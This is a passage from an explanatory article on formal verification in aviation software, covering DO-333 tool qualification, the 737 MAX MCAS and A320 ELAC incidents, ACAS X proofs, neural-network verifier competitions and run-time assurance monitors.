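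The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on what a fault in it could cause. There are five tool qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| How the project uses the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and the result justifies reducing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
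| It only automates a check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A prover can miss an error in the flight software, but unlike a code generator it can't insert one. Umer uses this difference to distinguish verification tools from development tools, and places provers at tool qualification level 4 or 5 (TQL-4 or TQL-5), the two least demanding levels. At these levels, an applicant doesn't have to meet objectives for the tool's own source code, which would be daunting for a prover that researchers have been extending for decades.

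Few makers of formal methods tools had attempted even these lower levels. NASA, encouraged by the FAA, paid Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa to investigate tool qualification between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a model checker. The researchers also tried having Kind 2 output a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. They then studied whether an applicant could qualify only that program instead of Kind 2.

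The idea works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and engineers want to prove that it never equals 7. The tool has to find a stronger fact, that the counter is always even. Searching the states one at a time would never end, and knowing only that the counter isn't 7 now doesn't rule out 7 at the next step, because the counter could be at 5. In a realistic program, finding such a fact can take sophisticated search methods and a lot of code.

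Once the tool has put that fact in its certificate, the checker has only three things to confirm:

1. The fact is true at the start, since 0 is even.
2. Each step preserves it, since adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.
3. It implies the property, since 7 is odd.

Suppose a fault in the model checker makes it report that the counter is always a multiple of 3. The checker rejects this at the second step, because 0 + 2 is not a multiple of 3. A faulty model checker can waste the engineers' time, but a correct checker will reject any false result it produces. The project can therefore install a new version of the model checker without having to trust it.

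If another tool translates the design into logic incorrectly, the checker will still accept a correct proof, but the proof will be about the wrong design. The applicant must therefore also check the translation or qualify the tool that produces it.

Isabelle/HOL, the prover used for the seL4 proofs, already works on a similar principle. Its small core checks every step, including steps that outside tools suggest. seL4's *Proofs & Certification* argues that Isabelle should be well able to meet DO-330, but adds that, to its developers' knowledge, nobody has yet qualified it for a DO-178C project.

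### Who has used DO-333

Manufacturers used proof on aircraft well before the DO-333 supplement existed. Moy recounts that Lockheed Martin used SPARK in 1997 for control software on the C-130J, a military transport, and that BAE Systems later proved critical properties of that software during maintenance. Airbus's work on the A380 followed in 2002, and DO-333 includes unit proof as an example.

In February 2017, five years after the supplement came out, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He blamed a lack of consensus on how to apply it, despite efforts to explain it. He also said that AdaCore had discussed its process for SPARK with the FAA and EASA, and that both looked favourably on applicants who used such methods. Moy had an interest in blaming missing instructions, since his company was offering to supply them. But his explanation fits Joyce's unanswered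 questions from 2011 and NASA's decision to pay for worked examples.

The FAA's 2017 advisory circular and EASA's AMC 20-115D both recognise DO-333, so applicants no longer have to argue that proof is permissible in principle. Each applicant still has to convince the authority that a particular method is sound, its assumptions are justified and its tools are dependable. The first applicant to do so with a given tool bears most of the cost and later applicants benefit, so every company has a reason to wait.

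The record since 2017 is better, though still short. Airbus has since adopted unit proof for all its new in-house avionics software. But a later edition of AdaCore's guide, which cites Moy's 2017 article, still calls experience with replacing tests "somewhat limited".

The qualification of CompCert for the ATR computer is the clearest public case of certification credit connected with proof on a civil aircraft. It is a major precedent for the step Moy considered hardest, but it isn't evidence that the ATR's application software was proved correct.

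Public records probably understate the use of DO-333, because manufacturers rarely publish their certification evidence. Even so, a supplier that wants to claim credit today has very few finished examples to cite, and the best-documented ones come from Airbus or companies that worked closely with it.

### What seL4 would still need for level A

seL4's developers say that its proofs provide assurance beyond the most stringent levels of existing certification schemes. This is fair as a statement about the strength of one kind of evidence. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, even the highest level requires only an informal argument that the code matches the design, while seL4 has a formal proof. But that standard also has separate requirements for testing, development practices and the assessment of vulnerabilities, which a proof doesn't meet.

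The seL4 proofs could support many of DO-178C's objectives on requirements, architecture and source code, and they are especially strong on the separation of partitions. But 21 of the 71 objectives at level A concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. An applicant would have to meet these with records of how people developed and controlled the software. Because seL4 began as a university research project, the applicant would have to find or reconstruct some of those records.

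The technical gaps depend on the processor. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, the binary proof could help show that the C proofs still hold after compilation. A company that chose 64-bit Arm or Intel would need another argument. On any of these processors, the company would have to verify the unproved assembly and start-up code by conventional means, including MC/DC where that applies, and would need a current upper limit on the kernel's response time.

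Justifying the assumptions could be harder than it looks. A company that applied for approval on 32-bit Arm in 2025 would have had to justify assuming that cache operations were safe, and the defect announced in 2026 showed that they were not. Reviewers would therefore need to examine the code and hardware behind each assumption instead of accepting a list.

The company would then have to qualify Isabelle or a smaller proof checker, test the kernel on the aircraft's computer, and decide how to handle features the aircraft doesn't use. It would also have to trace the kernel's specification to the needs of a particular aircraft, which seL4's developers can't do in advance. If that aircraft requires a flight control program to run every 20 milliseconds, someone has to show which kernel settings guarantee that. The program would also need its own level A evidence.

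## Checking what a proof leaves out

Every proof discussed so far, from Airbus's short C functions to the seL4 kernel, shows that code meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification can still require something dangerous, an assumption can be false, and the hardware can behave in a way nobody modelled. Failures on two certified airliners illustrate these gaps. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX seems to have done what its designers specified. On the Airbus A320, radiation may have changed a computer's data while the program was using it.

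### MCAS: correct software, unsafe requirements

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the larger engines pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control computer function that pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

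*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS moved the stabiliser when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and either of the two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

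On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The crash killed 157 people.

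The flight recorders show MCAS behaving as the NTSB says it was designed to. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA (2021) put the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, cites MCAS as evidence that functions affecting the whole aircraft carry a risk of "requirements determination and design errors". A unit proof of MCAS would probably have succeeded, because its contract would have specified that the software treat the sensor's reading as correct.

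Boeing had rated the effect of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and correct it immediately. To test this in a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false reading. On the real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had a harder problem to diagnose than those in the simulator.

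The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew and the crew who flew the same aircraft the previous evening each took about eight, according to Engineering News' *Indonesia report on 737 MAX crash faults Boeing design*. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Under DO-178C, a major effect requires only level C software, so a mistaken hazard rating can also weaken the evidence for the code.

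Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. It designed the system for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the extension, and that the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents.

### What formal analysis could have found in MCAS

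Model checking the requirements could have exposed the problem, provided that the model allowed a sensor to fail. Suppose engineers had asked a model checker to confirm that one faulty sensor can never leave the stabiliser more than 2.5 degrees nose-down from its proper setting. The checker could have returned a sequence like this one, which uses invented pilot inputs:

| Step | Event | Degrees nose-down from proper setting |
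|---|---|---|
| 1 | The left sensor sticks at a high reading and the flaps come up | 0 |
| 2 | MCAS moves the stabiliser by its full limit | 2.5 |
| 3 | The pilots trim back by 1 degree and stop | 1.5 |
| 4 | Five seconds pass, the reading is still high and MCAS acts again | 4.0 |

The limit on MCAS applied to each activation and not to the total, so repeated activations could exceed it. A careful engineer could find this sequence on paper, but a model checker would also cover sequences that seem too unlikely to discuss. Building the model would have required someone to assemble a complete description of MCAS, which the certification documents did not provide in one place.

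But the result depends on how the model represents the pilots. If engineers had included Boeing's assumption that pilots promptly and fully cancel every unwanted movement, step 3 would have returned the stabiliser to zero, and the checker would have reported no violation. An assume-guarantee contract would have made this assumption explicit, so a reviewer could question it. If a ten-second input moves the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, a pilot who responds after three seconds has 0.75 degrees to correct, and one who responds after eight seconds has 2 degrees. Only trials with ordinary pilots and realistic alarms can show which response time the model should use.

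Formal analysis of the requirements could therefore have caught the design error, but only if someone had modelled a failed sensor and not assumed an ideal pilot. Software development under DO-178C starts from existing system requirements, so most of this work would belong to an earlier stage, under the industry guideline ARP4754A. Boeing had chosen to follow that guideline, and the panel found that Boeing's processes could have met the guideline's objectives more robustly.

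### The A320's elevator and aileron computer

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from the crew. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the agency's records, reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude and 22 people had minor injuries. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, states that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

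The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus said that the vulnerability was limited to one type of ELAC running software version L104, and told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA made this mandatory in *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), warning that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. Reuters reported in *Airbus orders urgent software fix on A320 jets, threatening global flight disruptions* (2025) that the software change could affect around half the world's A320 fleet.

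The cause is still uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, describes a malfunction of the ELAC as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. BEA's notice says the event probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing Airbus cite this against the radiation theory. The two explanations are compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could cause a switch to the other.

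A software update can make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation even though the radiation acts on the hardware. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory or a processor. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners mainly rely on redundancy for protection, with several channels making the same calculation and a vote discarding the odd result. Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, suspects that the L104 update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had no protection of its own, but he calls this a guess. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests that L104 might act on a condition that L103+ did not use, and that corrupted data could trigger that condition. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the update was meant to protect against loss of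 control in flight.

### Proofs that allow for corrupted data

The rate limiter shows why an ordinary unit proof would not help. Suppose its previous output and its command are both 100, and a particle flips the bit worth 8,192 in the stored output. On the next cycle, the function reads the old value as 8,292 and, because the command is far lower, returns 8,290. Its contract requires this result, and the corrupted value is within the permitted input range. But the output has jumped by 8,190 units, and at 2 units per cycle it needs more than 80 seconds to return. Neither a search for overflow nor a verified compiler would help. seL4's proofs also assume that the hardware works as documented.

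Engineers can still prove something useful if they include the bit flip in the model. Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear software, for which EASA required protection against such errors. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If radiation can change at most one copy between checks, at least two copies still agree once the program has undone the reversal, so a majority vote returns the last value stored. This holds for every value and every bit. With the vote added, the original proof of the rate limiter applies again.

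A tool could also trace the data through a new software version and list any critical value that bypasses the vote. If Daniels is right about L104, that check could have caught the fault. The check depends on engineers correctly identifying the critical values, which his team did through a hazard analysis.

The proof does not cover cases where two particles corrupt two copies, or where one particle strikes a processor register just after the vote. Engineers need radiation measurements to judge how likely the double corruption is, and a second computer to detect the register error. Model checking suits the logic that compares such computers and switches between them, as Rockwell Collins found with its software for managing redundant equipment. If the fault was in the A320's switchover, a model that included corrupted data might have revealed it. Until investigators publish the mechanism, no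 one can say which of these analyses would have worked.

### How good is the record of certified software?

A sceptic could argue from these cases that proving code adds too little safety to justify its cost. On this view, software certified under DO-178 has an excellent record, and most of the remaining trouble comes from requirements and integration.

There is good evidence that software certified under DO-178 has a strong safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of such software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash, from any cause, per 2.5 to 3 million flights.

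However, the claim about crashes depends on what counts as a software failure. The two 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people on board, are consistent with the claim only if unsafe requirements don't count as software failures. Excluding them is reasonable when judging whether code meets its requirements, but it makes the record much less reassuring for passengers.

Counting crashes also leaves out faults that pilots survive, as in the A320 incident. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same sensor fault on the same aircraft, but they switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed.

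Even a record with no failures would be too short to confirm the target for the most critical functions, which Levy and Perl put at no more than one failure in a billion hours. If failures occur at random at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Engineers would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the software met the target. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 167 years to fly that many hours, and the software could not change in that time. The A320 family had flown for decades before L104, but mostly with other software.

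The safety record also cannot show how much DO-178 has contributed. Redundant computers, cautious design and trained pilots all prevent accidents, and no comparable fleet has flown without the standard.

### Do most remaining faults come from requirements and integration?

MCAS strongly supports the claim about requirements. The HACMS quadcopter's driver faults and the mismatch between two tools on the Little Bird support the claim about integration. The A320 is harder to classify because the NTSB's account refers to a concern with "software design", which could mean a missing requirement, a poor choice of architecture or a mistake in the code. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software concerned.

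These few cases can't establish what proportion of faults come from requirements. Accident investigators study dramatic failures, while manufacturers can correct an ordinary coding error in a routine update without explaining it publicly. Measuring the proportion would take a complete set of faults found in service, classified consistently.

Coding errors may be rare in service because manufacturers spend so much on finding them first. They might become common again if manufacturers cut this work, so their rarity doesn't mean that checking code is unimportant. Their rarity does suggest that replacing thorough unit tests with proofs would prevent few additional accidents.

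For conventional functions on an aircraft with pilots, the sceptic is probably right about that. But the argument applies to proofs of code, not to formal methods as a whole. Rockwell Collins' model checking of its cockpit display designs found errors of the kind the sceptic considers most important. A manufacturer with a limited budget and a good testing process might gain more safety by modelling its requirements than by proving its code correct.

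### What code proof can add anyway

A proof can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make software safer. If unit proof takes other companies less effort than unit testing, as it did at Airbus, they could keep the same safety level for less money, or spend the savings on checking requirements.

Security is a stronger reason, because the accident record mostly reflects faults that occur by chance. Suppose a function fails for just one value of a 64-bit input. Random inputs arriving 50 times a second would take about 12 billion years, on average, to hit that value. An attacker who has studied the code can send it on the first try. Testing has almost no chance of finding such a flaw, but a proof has to cover it. A White House report that Bernardi and colleagues quote calls testing "a necessary but insufficient step" towards reducing vulnerabilities at scale. The Little Bird had flown for years before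 the red team broke into its original software, and Boeing's engineers had little warning from its safety record.

Proof of the code won't stop an attacker who sends harmful commands that the requirements allow. But the sceptic's evidence from accidents has almost no bearing on whether proof protects against memory errors and broken isolation.

Autonomous functions also weaken the sceptic's argument because they are harder to test. Engineers can't test every combination of inputs to conventional control software, but they can usually choose representative tests because they know where its behaviour changes. A route planner that weighs weather, traffic and terrain may change its decision at boundaries that nobody can list. Engineers can instead prove a small checker correct, like the one in the fence example, and it works however the planner chose its waypoints.

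The sceptic's point about requirements still holds, since someone has to draw the fence in the right place. Mistakes in the requirements also matter more without a pilot. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the crew saved the aircraft by switching off a system that was doing what its designers had specified. On an autonomous aircraft, engineers would have to foresee the need for that intervention and build it in.

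## Proving autonomous and learned functions

The ground spoiler formula used three signals from inside the aircraft, so engineers could list every possible combination. When software decides where to fly, engineers have to judge it by whether the aircraft misses other traffic, clears a ridge or touches down on the runway. The specification therefore has to describe other pilots, terrain and weather as well as the program's inputs and outputs.

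*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance software for drones that the team developed to level B. They modelled the requirements in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches small examples for violations. The analyser found a case in which the software identified a threat but never manoeuvred, because the requirements didn't specify when to start a manoeuvre or which of several threats to handle first. After the team rewrote the requirements, the analyser found no further violation in examples with up to five objects of each type.

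The team also checked that the software detects all traffic within its surveillance range. But the model represents traffic only as a set of objects with distances and directions, so the check can't show that a sensor will pick out a grey aircraft against a grey cloud.

The gap is even wider with a camera, because no formula defines exactly which images show an aircraft. Engineers can only prove a related property, usually local robustness, which means that if the network labels a particular image "aircraft", it gives the same label to every image in which each pixel differs by no more than a set amount. This property is precise, but if the original label is wrong, the proof only shows that the network makes the same mistake on all of those images.

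Researchers have made more progress by proving facts about the aircraft's motion, a neural network's arithmetic, or a simple program that can take over from a complex one.

### Proving motion: the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

ACAS X is the FAA's successor to TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an imminent collision. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit either. Its designers modelled the probable outcomes of each action and had a computer optimise a huge table of scores, rather than writing rules for choosing the advice. The scoring penalises a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, far more than the small penalty for disturbing the pilot. In flight, ACAS X looks up its situation in the table and picks the advice with the best score. Nobody can review such a table line by line, so it poses much the same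 problem as learned software.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) first worked out when each advisory is safe from the physics, without using the table. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines discrete events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The aircraft with ACAS X also flies straight as seen from above, but its vertical speed can change. The pilot responds to most advisories within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of g, or about 8 feet per second squared.

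Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. A pilot who reacts at once reaches that climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet about 5.6 seconds after the advisory. By then the aircraft have closed by about 4,450 feet, and they must still be more than 500 feet apart, so the advisory is safe if they start more than about 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 8,950 feet.

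The safe region of an advisory is a set of intruder positions from which no compliant response leads to a near collision. Where climbing harder only increases the separation, it is enough to check the gentlest compliant response. Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas for safe regions that hold for any speeds and accelerations. They then used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision can occur in the model if ACAS X issues each advisory only inside its safe region.

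### Counterexamples in the ACAS X table

The researchers then compared the regions with the real table, which covers about 648 billion sample situations. The check took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives results for a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react. In 97.7% of situations, either the system's advice met the safety conditions or no available advice did. Because this figure includes situations where no advice met the conditions, it doesn't measure how often ACAS X is safe. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion situations, ACAS X gave advice that didn't meet the conditions when other available advice did.

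Many of these choices were deliberate. ACAS X often waits before disturbing the pilot and strengthens its advice later if necessary. When the 2016 analysis allowed for one later correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Some of those may also be harmless, because the conditions are conservative.

Others were real faults. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet ahead, 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. They are closing at 200 feet per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. If neither pilot reacts, the aircraft climbs 660 feet, the intruder descends to 100 feet above the aircraft's starting height, and they pass 560 feet apart. The table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft then gains 68 feet while levelling off, and the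 two pass 32 feet apart.

The ACAS X developers had already found this behaviour in simulation, but a similar counterexample led to improvements in how the system estimates timing. In another case, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table advises the pilot to keep descending, although a climb would avoid the intruder. The fastest descent it can advise later is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder catches up.

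Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the sample situations. If advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 6 at one sample point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next, A wins at the first point and B at the second, but C wins halfway between them, where the scores are 5, 5 and 6. Checking only the sample points would never examine C. The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground or when the other aircraft also has a collision-avoidance system.

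Intruders don't always fly straight, so in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot may make the worst possible choices. They had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Within those limits, they proved conditions under which the threatened aircraft's pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, though this doesn't show that the ACAS X table will recommend it.

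### How a neural network becomes a constraint problem

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can give horizontal advice to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate its 2-gigabyte table, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores the five possible advisories. Because the inputs are physical measurements and not pixels, engineers can write exact properties for the networks. One property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead.

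*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several such properties. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden nodes, while earlier purpose-built tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20. A hidden node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. This function, max(0, sum), is called a ReLU.

An example network has two nodes. Its input x is an aircraft's deviation from its track, between −10 and 10 metres, and its output should never exceed 10. The nodes compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output is a + b. A solver checks for a violation by searching for values of x, a and b that satisfy both equations, the limits on x, and a + b > 10.

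Only the two ReLUs are nonlinear, and each becomes linear once the solver fixes whether its sum is positive. If x is positive, a is x and b is 0, so the output is x, which is at most 10. If x is negative, a is 0 and b is −x, so the output is −x, which is also at most 10. If x is 0, the output is 0. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Reluplex does well in practice by delaying the split into cases. It lets nodes temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem in two only when the same node keeps needing repair. The deepest searches reached about 70 nested splits of a possible 300.

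Even so, Reluplex needed more than four and a half days of computing to prove one property for 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which means the specification was at fault. For a different property, Reluplex found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, and the researchers planned to have the network retrained.

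### What solvers could prove by 2026

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy for neural network verifiers, which compete every year. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Three of the 2026 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

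The leading tools combine case splitting with range tracking from abstract interpretation. In the two-node network, range tracking alone limits a and b to at most 10 each, so it raises a false alarm that the output could be as high as 20. Splitting the inputs at zero removes the false alarm. For large networks, splitting often takes too long. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that tools that scale to such networks are usually sound but incomplete, so they may fail to prove a true property.

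The table gives the best result by any single tool on some of the 2026 problems. A tool settles a problem if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Sensible advice in stated encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Collins component-life predictor | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction stays in range or moves the right way | 62 of 62 |
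| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simpler formula | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | Not reported | Label survives small pixel changes | 38 of 60 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |

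The number of parameters, like the number of lines of code, is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of nodes that can switch between zero and positive within the permitted range of inputs matters more. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The competition also included vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with about 70,000 parameters, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled only 123 of those 200 problems.

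The permitted changes to images are also tiny, far smaller than those a cloud passing over a runway would cause. One benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. One network trained to be provable labels 84% of its test photographs correctly. For 66%, the label is correct and also proved not to change when every pixel shifts by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 58% and 35%.

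The taxiing controller steers an aircraft from camera images, yet the tools settled every problem because the solver dealt with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for variations in the scene. A second neural network, placed in front of the controller, generates a picture of the taxiway from them. The proofs cover every picture this network can produce within the permitted ranges, but they don't cover snow or a parked truck if it never learned to draw them.

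The tools sometimes give incorrect answers. The organisers marked one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect. One source of error is that many algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds. These algorithms may therefore not be sound in the sense that DO-333 requires.

The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, like the certificates that NASA's researchers tried with Kind 2. It would then matter much less who wrote the tool. An AI system, following people's instructions, wrote the code for Vibecheck, which came second with no answers marked incorrect.

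### Learned components in real avionics

EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, in April 2023. Collins cites it in the description of its component-life benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, and argues there that checking a trained network's correctness and robustness is a crucial step towards showing that it has no unintended functions. Structural coverage can't help as it does in conventional software, because a few tests will run every line of a neural network's code while exercising almost none of its learned behaviour.

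The Collins networks estimate how long a part such as a bearing will last from a series of sensor readings. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay stable when a few readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to fall within an expected range for given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. An engineer would recognise these properties as requirements for a network that might go into an aircraft. However, the network doesn't steer the aircraft, and its main purpose is to help plan maintenance.

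If a network steers the aircraft, a safety proof must connect the network's outputs to the aircraft's motion. The ACAS Xu proofs can show that a network advises a strong right turn, but not that the turn is sharp enough to avoid a collision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) makes this connection. It starts from a proof about motion, like the one for ACAS X, and derives the property that the network must satisfy, which a network verifier then checks. For networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, it proves safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and maps all the unsafe regions in others. This is the most complete kind of guarantee available for a learned flight function, though it still takes the intruder's position as given.

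### Run-time assurance: proving the monitor instead

If engineers can't prove a function correct, they can put a simple monitor beside it and prove the monitor correct instead. In this approach, called run-time assurance, the monitor switches control to a trusted fallback when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit.

Suppose a learned planner controls an aircraft that must stay above 500 feet and is descending at 50 feet per second. The fallback pulls up at 8 feet per second squared until the descent stops. The monitor checks the height every 0.2 seconds, and after a failed check the fallback takes up to 0.8 seconds to take effect. The planner may therefore influence the aircraft for one second after the last check that passed. In that second, it might increase the descent rate by 8 feet per second.

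In general, let v be the rate of descent, T the total delay, p the planner's greatest downward acceleration and f the fallback's upward acceleration. The most height that the aircraft can lose is:

vT + pT²/2 + (v + pT)²/(2f)

With these numbers, the aircraft loses 54 feet during the delay and 210 feet during the pull-up, or 264 feet in all. A check should therefore pass only if the aircraft is above 764 feet. If the monitor recalculates this threshold from the current rate of descent at every check, the aircraft can't go below 500 feet, whatever the planner does.

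These numbers are hard to justify. If the total delay is 2 seconds instead of 1, the margin grows from 264 to 388 feet. Engineers therefore need a proven upper limit on the delay, including the monitor's running time, the operating system's response, the switch itself and the movement of the control surfaces. The pull-up must also achieve 8 feet per second squared when the aircraft is heavy, slow or in sinking air, and only flight tests can establish that.

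Sensor errors increase the margin the monitor needs. If the altimeter may read 30 feet too high and the measured rate of descent may be 2 feet per second too low, the monitor needs 311 feet. That margin is enough only while the errors stay within those limits. If the altimeter sticks at 1,000 feet, every check passes until the aircraft hits the ground. The monitor therefore needs a sensor that doesn't fail together with the planner's, or several sensors that it can compare.

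A false reading in the other direction makes the monitor take over when nothing is wrong. The MCAS accidents show how dangerous that can be. Engineers have to prove that the fallback is safe whenever it might start, including when it starts by mistake.

The monitor's code is the easy part to verify. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles, and a compiler turns them into C. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool that automatically proves that the C code behaves like the original monitor. They built it in just under a year, and it exposed several faults in Copilot. One was that the function for the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used this function on vertical speed would have classified level flight as a climb. The proof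 doesn't show that the monitor enforces what people intended, which Scott and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

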